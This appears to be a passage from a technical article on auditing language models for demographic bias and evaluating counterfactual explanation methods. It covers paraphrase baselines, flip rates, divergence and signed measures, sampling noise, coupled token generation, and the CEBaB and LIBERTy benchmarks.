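Two edits that change the same number of tokens don't necessarily disrupt the text equally either. Replacing "he" with "she" and replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" both change one token, but only the second alters how the patient describes the pain.

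### Three ways to measure the change

The first is the flip rate, which ignores any shift that leaves the answer the same.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the full lists of answer probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the lists for the two texts and $M$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

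where $k$ runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no answer in common. The table compares it with the flip rate and with the change in log-odds for a yes-or-no question.

| Probability of "yes" | Answer flips? | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | Yes | 0.007 | +0.40 |

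The first shift is the largest by JSD, but the flip rate doesn't capture it. The shifts in the second and third rows go in opposite directions, but neither measure distinguishes them.

To compare an edit with its paraphrase, Yang and colleagues subtract one divergence from the other for each text:

$$D_i = \text{JSD}\big(f(x_i), f(\tilde{x}_i)\big) - \text{JSD}\big(f(x_i), f(x_i^*)\big)$$

For each text, $D_i$ is the divergence between $f(x_i)$ and $f(\tilde{x}_i)$ minus the divergence between $f(x_i)$ and $f(x_i^*)$, where $x_i$ is the original, $\tilde{x}_i$ the targeted edit, $x_i^*$ the paraphrase, and $f$ gives the list of answer probabilities. A t-test shows whether the mean of $D_i$ is reliably above zero. If 100 texts have a mean of 0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error is 0.002, so the mean is three standard errors above zero. Pairing the two divergences reduces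 the noise from texts for which small wording changes shift the model's answer probabilities, because these texts tend to have a high divergence in both terms. For flip rates, the researchers redraw the texts at random 1,000 times, keeping each text's edit and paraphrase together, and check how often the difference between the two flip rates is zero or below.

The third measure is a signed regression coefficient. Let $y$ be the log-odds of one answer, and let $s_i$ be +1 if the edit turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. The regression is

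$$y(\tilde{x}_i) - y(x_i^*) = \beta s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Suppose two edits towards a woman give differences of −0.7 and −0.3, and two edits towards a man give +0.6 and +0.4. Reversing the signs of the last two and averaging all four gives $\beta = -0.5$. Random sensitivity to wording averages out in $\beta$ but inflates the two unsigned measures.

### Which effects exceeded the baseline

Gourabathina and colleagues created MedPerturb, a dataset of patient descriptions, and concluded that changes of gender and style influence language models more than they influence clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated part of that study with 100 descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models. Each model judged whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits to the descriptions swapped the patient's gender, removed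 it, added expressions of uncertainty, or made the language more colourful.

Testing each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model on five measures makes 120 tests. Five were significant after a correction for multiple testing, and all five concerned colourful language and the smaller model. The 120 tests aren't separate findings, because the five measures describe the same responses. Two of the 24 combinations showed an effect.

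The result depended on whether the baseline was matched. As a second baseline, the researchers put the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before each description. On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped the larger model's answers 10 percentage points more often than this added sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a matched paraphrase. Changes to gender flipped answers no more often than either baseline.

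DiscrimEval contains decisions, such as whether to approve a request, about people whose age, race and gender are stated. In Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 relative to a baseline of a 60-year-old white man. That would raise a 50% probability of "yes" to 73%. But none of the 14 demographic contrasts had an effect significantly different from that of matched paraphrases on any of the five measures.

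The same approach found an effect in Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies with the professors and nurses. Both Qwen3 models showed the drop of about 0.5 in log-odds described earlier, which hardly changed the flip rate. In a smaller sample of 1,724 biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model's excess flip rate was no longer significant, but JSD and the regression still gave very strong evidence of an effect.

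A test that rules out so many effects might be insensitive, so Yang and colleagues ran two controls. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the baseline. For the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth, another distance between probability lists, was just significant (p = 0.046).

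These controls rule out gross failures but provide little evidence about small effects, since an edit that reverses nearly every answer is easy to detect. In more informative simulations, the tests gave false alarms about 4% of the time when no effect was added. JSD usually detected moderate effects, while the flip rate often did little better than chance.

### When direction matters more than amount

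The tests on DiscrimEval used only unsigned measures, which is a serious limitation for an audit of discrimination. Suppose stating a person's race raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half and lowers them by 1 in the other half. If the starting probabilities are near one half, JSD is about the same for both, so the race effect doesn't exceed the paraphrase baseline. But the average signed change is 1 for race and 0 for paraphrasing, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.12.

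Yang and colleagues left out the signed regression because each DiscrimEval contrast compares a category with one fixed profile. They could still have run a t-test on the signed changes. The result of 0 out of 14 shows that the demographic edits didn't cause detectably more change than rewording, but it doesn't show whether the changes consistently favoured one group.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) shows that the model that changes its answers most often can differ from the one whose changes most favor one group. Five models assigned urgency levels to 9,346 pairs of emergency patients that differed in gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer most often, in 43.8% of pairs, but almost equally often in each direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent than the man about 2.15 times as often as the reverse. Ranking the models by flip rate would put Nemotron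 first, although it is DeepSeek's errors that systematically disadvantage women.

For signed measures, comparing against a paraphrase matters less if edits go in both directions, because any average shift caused by paraphrasing then cancels, as does a constant amount of polish. In Bias in Bios, the larger model's coefficient was −0.485 when measured against paraphrases and −0.488 against a fixed sentence.

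When edits go in only one direction, the choice of baseline can determine the result. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on 50 descriptions of patients in pain. Changing the patient from White to Asian had a coefficient of −0.087 when the baseline was an added fixed sentence and −0.004 when it was a paraphrase, and only the first was significant. For a change from White to Black, the coefficients were +0.034 and +0.117. The gap between the two baselines is 0.083 in both comparisons, so it reflects how the added sentence and the paraphrase moved the model, not race. With such edits, it is safer to subtract the output for the original text and to report the paraphrase's own average shift beside the result.

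### What the comparison can't settle

A paraphrase may still change the meaning. "Fairly intense" arguably describes a stronger pain than "somewhat intense", and a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. Such changes raise the baseline, so a real effect of gender has to be larger to exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative.

The medical samples are also small. With 100 texts, flip rates near 10% and the correction for 12 tests, the edit's flip rate would have to be roughly 11 percentage points higher than the paraphrase's for the difference to be significant. The test would usually miss a 5-point difference, even though one that size would matter to patients.

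Even a precise result of no excess would mean only that the model responds no more to gender than to wording, not that it is fair. A model that changes one diagnosis in seven when the patient's gender changes still treats some patients differently for no medical reason, and its sensitivity to harmless rewording makes it unreliable in other ways too.

Even when an edit changes a model's score more than paraphrasing does, something other than the concept may explain the difference. Paraphrases capture ordinary variation in wording, but not an oddity that every targeted edit introduces. If a phrase like "White president" lowers the score because people rarely write it, ordinary paraphrases of the sentence won't contain anything equally odd. The edit's effect will then exceed the paraphrase baseline, and a larger sample will only make the difference more statistically significant.

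When a targeted edit has a known peculiarity, a better control shares it. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) used such a control in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* to study whether a user's biased remark makes a model's decisions more biased. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average bias score was 0.350 with no remark, 0.436 with a neutral remark and 0.401 with a biased one. Without the neutral condition, the biased remark would seem to raise the score by 0.051. But adding even a neutral remark raised it by 0.086, and making the remark biased then lowered it by 0.035. Because the scores ignore the direction of the bias, some of the 0.086 increase may be extra variability, but the comparison still reverses the apparent effect of the biased content.

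The baseline should also come from the model under test. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) estimated a general baseline of about 5% from 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. Demographic edits flipped 2.2% of decisions on average across 11 models, and they inferred that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. But the models' overall flip rates ranged from 1.1% to 7.7%, so a single 5% baseline is probably far too high for the models with the lowest rates.

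They also compared each targeted edit with 20 random word substitutions of the same length. Random words can make a sentence meaningless, and the effect of that damage might match or exceed a real effect, so a paraphrase is the fairer comparison.

### Randomness in the answers

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so even an unchanged prompt can produce different answers. This randomness, which the temperature setting controls, is a separate problem from sensitivity to wording.

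Researchers can use repeated sampling to test whether an edit changes a model's answers by more than chance. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original MedPerturb prompt and ten to its edited version. They then pooled each pair's 20 answers and made 10,000 random splits into two groups of ten. If the original and edited groups differ more than the groups in nearly all the random splits, the edit has changed the model's behaviour.

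By this test, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the sampling noise, including gender swaps on two of the three questions for the larger model. Of the 14, 12 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The edits in those cases probably did affect the answers, but no more than rewording might have. Part of the drop may come from differences between the tests. They use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is stricter because it requires the edit to change the output more than a paraphrase did, not just to change it.

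The amount of noise varies a great deal by model and by decision, so an auditor needs a separate figure for each model and each decision. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 unchanged patient descriptions repeatedly through six models. Two runs disagreed in 2.5% to 23.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. For one model, the disagreement rate was 2.2% for decisions to escalate to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, a judgement for which the prompt gave no criteria.

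Bellibatlu and colleagues also show why a flip rate close to this noise is weak evidence of fairness. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the model recommends a treatment for the two versions of a text. With one answer to each version,

$$P(\text{flip}) = p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (q-p)^2$$

The first two terms add up to the noise, which is how often the model's answers to the same version differ, averaged over the two versions. Only the last term comes from the edit. If $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.4$, the noise is 45% and the flip rate is 46%, so a difference of ten percentage points between $p$ and $q$ adds only one point to the flip rate.

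McNemar's test, a signed test that compares the number of flips in each direction, detects such an effect much more easily. With 500 pairs, we would expect about 230 flips, 140 towards treatment and 90 away from it. If the edit had no effect, both directions would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur about one time in a thousand. The test needs only one answer per text, but it misses effects that cancel out because they go in opposite directions in different texts.

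Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable word each time. In the same study, this eliminated inconsistent answers in three of four models that the researchers ran themselves, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Zero temperature also changes the system under test, because a shift in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the answer every time, while a shift from 0.60 to 0.90 never does. An audit should use the temperature at which people will use the model.

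Young and Matthews reported a flip rate of only 0.4% when they repeated unchanged prompts, so randomness can't explain flip rates of 10% to 44%. Sensitivity to wording might still explain part of them.

### Reusing the same random numbers

Another way to reduce sampling noise is coupled sampling, which uses the same random numbers for both prompts. A model can choose a word by adding a separate random number to the log-probability of each candidate and picking the candidate with the highest total. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator at each step so that they can recreate these numbers. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, start with an existing text and infer random numbers that could have produced it.

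Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 on the original text and 0.7 on the edited text. The table shows what happens when the model answers each prompt once.

| | Independent sampling | Coupled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in "yes" answers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of pairs with different answers | 46% | 10% |
| Variance of the difference | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Both methods estimate the same average effect, but coupling needs a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) found that coupling needed up to 75% fewer samples when comparing different models on the same questions. The same algebra applies to one model and two prompts, as long as the answers tend to rise and fall together.

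Coupling, which reuses the same random numbers for both versions of a text, doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to wording. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who ends up alone and full of regret. When they changed the name to Maeve and reused the random numbers, the story began the same way but ended with the captain reunited with a lost love. Because the random numbers were the same, the new name must have changed the word probabilities, but a small change could have tipped a near-tie between two words and redirected the rest of the story. The different ending therefore isn't evidence that the model strongly associates either name with its ending.

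Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that coupling isn't necessary for a valid counterfactual, because running the edited prompt again already shows what the model might have answered, and that coupling favors answers close to the original. The choice of method doesn't matter for an average effect, since both methods estimate the same quantity, but it does matter for flip rates, as the 46% and 10% in the table show. A coupled flip rate is comparable only with a baseline that also uses coupling. Coupling also requires control over the sampling process, which most commercial models don't offer.

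### Counting only large effects

Researchers can restrict their claims to effects too large for ordinary noise to explain, instead of testing for a small excess over a baseline. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues use this approach in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026) to label thousands of claims about what causes a model's behaviour. They draw 30 responses to each prompt. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the behaviour's frequency changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes by at most 15. They leave out claims that fall between these thresholds.

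In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", 1 of 30 responses made the error, a drop of 83 percentage points.

When a behaviour occurs half the time and each prompt gets 30 responses, sampling alone gives the difference in rates a standard deviation of about 13 points. An edit with no effect would almost never produce a difference of 50 points. The lower threshold is less reliable, since an edit with a true effect of 30 points would fall below it roughly one time in ten.

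A high threshold doesn't remove sensitivity to wording, because a trivial edit can cause a huge change. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose protagonist changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt. They therefore use language-model judges to filter unstable behaviours and edits that change several things at once out of their evaluation data.

These thresholds work for finding causes of striking behaviour, but not for most audits of discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues found a gap of 3.7 percentage points in loan approvals between religious groups. That gap would count as "false" under these thresholds, although it could affect thousands of applicants. To detect effects of that size, an auditor needs many pairs, a signed measure and controls that have the same peculiarities as the edit.

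## When the reference counterfactuals are themselves imperfect

Gat and colleagues ranked rewriters and matching methods by how closely each reproduced the effects measured with CEBaB's human edits. Those edits served as reference counterfactuals, texts that researchers treat as correct when they score other methods. If the references are flawed, a method can score well by sharing their flaws. Toker and colleagues later scored many of the same methods against references made in a different way and found the reverse order.

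### Two ways to score a method

Suppose a hiring model assigns a probability to each of three verdicts. A researcher estimates the effects of more education and of longer experience, once with reference texts and once with a method under test, called method B. Each effect is a list of three changes in probability, one for each verdict. The numbers are invented.

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
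|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, education | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Reference, experience | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Reference, education minus experience | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Method B, education | −0.38 | +0.14 | +0.24 |
| Method B, experience | −0.34 | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Method B, education minus experience | −0.04 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

The error distance measures how far an estimated effect $\hat{e}$ is from the reference effect $e$. It averages the three distances that Abraham and colleagues used:

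$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert + \left[1-\frac{e\cdot\hat{e}}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert\hat{e}\rVert}\right] + \Big|\lVert e\rVert-\lVert\hat{e}\rVert\Big|\right)$$

The terms are the L2 distance, the cosine distance and the norm difference. For method B, these three terms average 0.04 for education and 0.07 for experience, so its error distance is about 0.06.

Order-faithfulness measures whether a method ranks effects correctly. For each verdict, we check whether the difference between the method's two effect estimates has the same sign as the difference between the two reference effects. Method B gets the sign right for "not recommended" and "potential hire" but wrong for "recommended", so it scores 2/3. Random guessing would score about 1/2. We compare signed effects, so −0.5 ranks below +0.1.

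The two scores can favor different methods. A method that halves every reference effect (method A) has an error distance of 0.14, more than twice that of method B, but it ranks the effects perfectly. Method A is better for finding which concept matters most, while method B is better for reporting the size of an effect.

### The reversal

The table shows the scores on both benchmarks. Lower errors and higher order-faithfulness are better.

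| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.28–0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an embedding trained to find counterfactuals | 0.52 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Matching on predicted labels (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general-purpose embeddings | 0.59 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned to predict the outcome | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

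Rewriting was the best method on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy it did worse than every matching method with reported results. The fine-tuned encoder, a network that turns a text into an embedding, was no better than random matching on CEBaB but ranked first on LIBERTy.

We can compare how the methods rank on the two benchmarks, but not their scores. The benchmarks use different texts and explained models, and CEBaB has five possible ratings while LIBERTy has three outcomes. The error distance also tends to grow with the size of the effects. An error of 0.34 on LIBERTy therefore isn't evidence that matching was more accurate there than on CEBaB.

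### How the LIBERTy pairs are made

LIBERTy's references are structural counterfactuals, meaning texts regenerated from a fully specified causal model with everything random held fixed. Toker and colleagues write an equation for each concept, with a random term for whatever the other concepts don't explain. A program draws values for all the concepts, causes before effects. It also draws a persona (a few informal facts about the person) and a template (the structure of the text). GPT-4o then writes the text from the concept values, persona and template, without seeing the causal graph.

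To make the counterfactual, the program sets one concept to a new value, keeps every random term the same, and recalculates whatever depends on that concept. GPT-4o then writes a second text from the new values, using the same persona and template.

One printed pair starts from an interview with an African American man who is a psychiatric nurse. The program changes the nurse's gender to female. In the causal model, gender influences a nurse's department much as it influences an applicant's education, so the nurse in the second interview works in intensive care.

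GPT-4o writes both texts at temperature zero, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Random sampling would make the two texts differ in unrecorded ways. But without personas and templates, each combination of concept values would produce only one text, and the texts would all be much alike.

The benchmark has three datasets:

| Dataset | Type of text | What the explained model predicts | Pairs | Average length |
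|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 words |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 words |
| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three grades of applicant | 998 | 313 words |

The graph for workplace violence comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota. The templates for the other two datasets come from real texts (1,310 Reddit posts and 342 personal statements). In the disease data, the arrows run from the disease to the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the true diagnosis, but it may well change the model's prediction.

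Toker and colleagues argue that the equations needn't describe the real world, because the benchmark tests whether a method recovers a concept's effect on a model, and a model's response to a text doesn't depend on how the text was produced. This is a fair defence of the scoring, but the method that does best on GPT-4o's CVs may not do best on CVs that people wrote.

### Why the order might have changed

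Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the references. People and language models both edit the text they are given, so a model's rewrite easily resembles a human edit, especially in a short review. They argue that CEBaB therefore mostly tests how well a method imitates human editing. LIBERTy's references and the texts available for matching both come from the causal model, which the rewriter has no access to.

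The CEBaB results fit this account in one respect, since the best rewriter was T5, which had trained on edits from the same pool of editors. Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets and again found rewriting best, but GPT-4 had written the reference tweets by editing, and ChatGPT wrote the rewrites being tested. They acknowledge that the references were model-generated. The tweet comparison therefore doesn't test whether rewriting would also do best if the references were not made by editing.

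Human editors do not always change as little as possible. Abraham and colleagues report that the normalised edit distances in CEBaB cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, which means that many of the reference edits replaced much of the review.

**Total and direct effects.** LIBERTy's references include the consequences of a change, so they measure total effects. A rewriter told to change an applicant from a woman to a man isn't told that, under the equations, this change also gives the applicant a master's degree. Two results suggest that this missing information isn't the main cause of the reversal.

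Approx searches for a text in which every other concept has the same value, and allows one mismatch only when it finds no perfect match. It therefore estimates something close to the direct effect, which is the wrong target here. It still beat rewriting by 0.45 to 0.55.

The disease data provide even stronger evidence that ignorance of the causal model is not the problem. Five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so their total and direct effects are the same and the rewriter doesn't need to infer any knock-on changes. Not knowing the causal model should therefore matter least on this dataset, but rewriting had its highest error there, at 0.67, compared with 0.47 on the nurse interviews and 0.52 on the CVs.

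The disease data also account for much of the reversal. On the nurse interviews, rewriting had a lower error than matching with general-purpose embeddings (0.47 against 0.51), and on the CVs their errors were nearly equal (0.52 against 0.50).

One possible reason is how GPT-4o expresses the absence of a symptom. In one printed pair, where the second version removes a slight weakness, the regenerated post doesn't mention tiredness. A rewriter might instead write "I don't feel weak", and a classifier could respond to the word "weak".

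Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CVs, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rewriter. They chose the prompt that names the confounders and mediators and describe it as the best, but they report an error of 0.57 for it and 0.54 for a prompt called "Fix All". Despite its name, the printed "Fix All" prompt tells the model that concepts linked to the target "may require adjustments", so the experiment can't show whether holding everything fixed works better. The errors for all four prompts were between 0.54 and 0.59, so the choice of prompt probably had little to do with the reversal.

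Matching may have won because GPT-4o wrote both the references and the 500 texts from which the matching methods chose. A matched text therefore expresses "strong fever" or "medium socioeconomic status" in much the same way as the reference does, while Gemini's edits may not. On both benchmarks, the winning method drew on texts from the same source as the references (human editors for T5, GPT-4o for the matches). This explanation also fits the disease data, where the causal relations among symptoms can't be responsible for the result. Having GPT-4o do the rewriting, or matching against posts written by people, would test it.

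The winning fine-tuned encoder resembles one of the five explained models, since both are DeBERTa networks trained to predict the outcome. Its error was 0.16 when explaining that model, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, rewriting had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43, while the encoder's was 0.50. The encoder's average advantage may therefore not carry over to large general-purpose models.

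The encoder's success is still puzzling because matching on the outcome tends to hide effects. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task gives the encoder more meaningful neighbours, but this doesn't explain why the same idea failed on restaurant reviews.

The LIBERTy texts are several times as long as a typical short review, so a rewriter has more places to miss a concept or contradict itself. The published comparison doesn't vary length separately, so this explanation remains open. The matching scores also average three candidates per text, which reduces noise. This is unlikely to account for the whole gap on LIBERTy, because averaging ten matches on CEBaB lowered the error of Approx only from 0.58 to 0.49.

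For Llama 3.1 8B on the disease data, rewriting had an order-faithfulness of 0.10, far below the 0.50 of random guessing. Poor estimates alone are unlikely to produce such a low score. A likelier cause is ties, where a rewrite leaves the model's output unchanged and the estimated difference of zero matches neither a positive nor a negative difference. But ties don't explain the reversal, because leaving Llama out raises rewriting's average only to 0.54, while the fine-tuned encoder's rises to 0.78.

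These results support the general point that the reference counterfactuals can determine which method ranks first. They give less support to the specific claim that rewriting fails because it ignores the causal model.

### Whether a regenerated text is a minimal edit

A minimal edit makes no off-target change. But GPT-4o writes the second text in each LIBERTy pair from scratch instead of editing the first, and the printed pairs show how much can change as a result.

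The nurse interviews differ in ways that don't follow from the nurse's gender or department. The man is called James, while the woman has no name. James says he first trained as a registered nurse and then found his calling as a licensed practical nurse. The woman says she trained as a practical nurse because she wanted to start quickly. The interviewer also asks some questions in a different order.

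Another pair changes an applicant's socioeconomic background from low to medium. The regenerated CV adds that she has led teams, increased client engagement and has "a proven track record of delivering results". It also drops a remark about persevering despite her background. In the causal model, socioeconomic status influences nothing except volunteering and the final verdict, directly or indirectly. The new achievements are therefore off-target changes, and a hiring model would probably respond to them.

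Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by defining GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the data, so whatever it writes from the new values is the correct counterfactual. This is consistent, but it changes the estimand. The reference effect now measures how the model's output would change if this process had started from a different background, and it includes GPT-4o's habits when it writes about applicants with that background.

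A perfect edit can score badly against such references. Suppose changing a candidate's background from "low" to "medium" raises a hiring model's score by 0.02, and mentioning team leadership raises it by 0.10. If the regenerated CV contains both changes, the reference effect is 0.12. A rewriter that changes only the background gets 0.02, so its estimate is counted as wrong by 0.10. If GPT-4o tends to mention leadership whenever the background is medium, a matched CV will often mention it too, and matching will look more accurate than the rewriter.

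Other differences between the two texts may be accidental. Temperature zero reproduces the same text only if the prompt stays the same. Changing one value in the prompt can also change unrelated parts of the text, as a new name did in Captain Lyra's story. These changes add noise to the references.

Toker and colleagues' sensitivity scores suggest that this noise can be considerable. The scores add up absolute changes, so noise doesn't cancel. On the nurse interviews, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B lie between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, from race to department, while GPT-4o's scores on the same pairs range from 0.256 to 1.203. We would expect scores as uniform as Llama's from a model that reacts mainly to rewording. If Llama does react this way, its reference ranking of effects is mostly noise, and no method could reproduce it. All five matching methods had an order-faithfulness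 between 0.50 and 0.56 for Llama on this dataset, which is about what guessing would give.

GPT-4o's scores on the CVs may have a similar floor. Four of the eight concepts have scores between 0.208 (gender) and 0.251, so some or all of the gender score could be a response to rewording.

Thirteen annotators checked the generated texts. They rated how likely it was that the same person had written the second text in a parallel world where the concept had another value. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5. A text can score well on this test even with a new career history, because annotators weren't asked whether everything else stayed the same. They also found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the CVs, so some CV references may not express the intended change.

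A paraphrase baseline for the references would show how much of the reference effect comes from regeneration. A researcher could list the same facts in a different order in GPT-4o's prompt, have it write the text again, and record how much the explained model's output changes. Averaging the output over several regenerated texts would reduce the random variation. Toker and colleagues mention averaging as an alternative to deterministic decoding, along with methods that control the random numbers. Neither approach would remove a consistent tendency in GPT-4o's writing, such as adding achievements to the CVs of better-off applicants.

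### A theorem about ranking effects

Gat and colleagues support the use of counterfactual texts with a theorem as well as experiments. It states that explanation methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, whatever process generated the data. In symbols, if $S(C)$ is the method's estimate for a change in concept $C$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}(C_1) > \text{CaCE}(C_2)$$

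This sounds as if any reasonable rewriter or matching method will rank concepts correctly. But the appendix gives "approximated counterfactual" a narrow meaning. Let $x^{\star}$ be the true counterfactual and $\tilde{x}$ the approximation. The text $\tilde{x}$ qualifies only if

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x^{\star}) + \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\epsilon] = 0$$

The errors in the model's output must average zero. Averaging both sides then removes $\epsilon$, so the estimated effects equal the true effects on average and must have the same order.

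The theorem therefore assumes that there is no systematic error. In the earlier example, the editor raises the polish of every edited text by 0.5, and the model's score rises by 0.8 per unit of polish. The average error is 0.4, so these texts aren't approximated counterfactuals in the theorem's sense, however good they look to a reader. The definition also depends on the model $f$. The same texts would qualify for a model that ignores polish, so certifying a rewriter for one model doesn't justify relying on the theorem for every model.

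A weaker assumption would be enough to get the ranking right. Suppose the true effects are $\tau_1 > \tau_2$ and the average errors in their estimates are $b_1$ and $b_2$. The method ranks the effects correctly on average if

$$b_2 - b_1 < \tau_1 - \tau_2$$

If two concepts have true effects of 0.5 and 0.3, a method can overstate the smaller effect by up to 0.2 more than the larger one before their order changes. The difference in error can easily exceed 0.2 when a rewriter handles some concepts much better than others.

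The theorem's other half concerns methods that see only texts, outputs and the values of one concept at a time. Gat and colleagues show that a hidden confounder can always make such a method fail. Using the same two effects, suppose a new model adds 0.4 to its output whenever the first concept has its original value, and subtracts 0.4 whenever a hidden property is present. If the two always occur together in ordinary data, the changes cancel and the method notices nothing. But an intervention on the concept leaves the hidden property in place, so the true effect falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and drops below 0.3. (The paper's formula has these two signs the wrong way round, but the argument works once they are swapped.)

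The theorem is a sound warning about naive comparisons, but it doesn't compare the two kinds of method fairly. It assumes that the errors of counterfactual methods average zero, while evaluating the other methods in a setting designed to make them fail. One could just as easily design a rewriter whose errors lead a counterfactual method to rank two effects wrongly.

Gat and colleagues describe a case in which the assumption may fail. A patient reports a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and a cough can cause a sore throat. To estimate the cough's total effect, they asked GPT-4 to make the cough weaker and told it that this could affect the throat. One rewrite left the soreness almost unchanged, and another made it milder. They acknowledge that a language model may not produce these outcomes in the right proportions. If a weaker cough would relieve the throat in 80% of patients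 but GPT-4 relieves it in only half of its rewrites, the average error won't be zero for a model that responds to sore throats. They suggest giving the rewrites different weights, which requires knowing the true proportions. Here, rewrites with a milder sore throat would get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the others 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

LIBERTy offers a rough test of the theorem's conclusion, because Toker and colleagues also ranked whole concepts by the size of their average effects. On the disease data, rewriting put 48% of the pairs of concepts in the right order, and matching with the fine-tuned encoder put 88% in the right order. If the rewriter's errors averaged zero, its ranking should approach the reference ranking as the number of counterfactual pairs grows. The data has 932 such pairs covering 42 different changes of a symptom, or about 22 per change, so chance must have caused some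 of the mistakes. But matching did much better against the same reference ranking, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, and the rewriter's errors relative to these references probably don't average zero.
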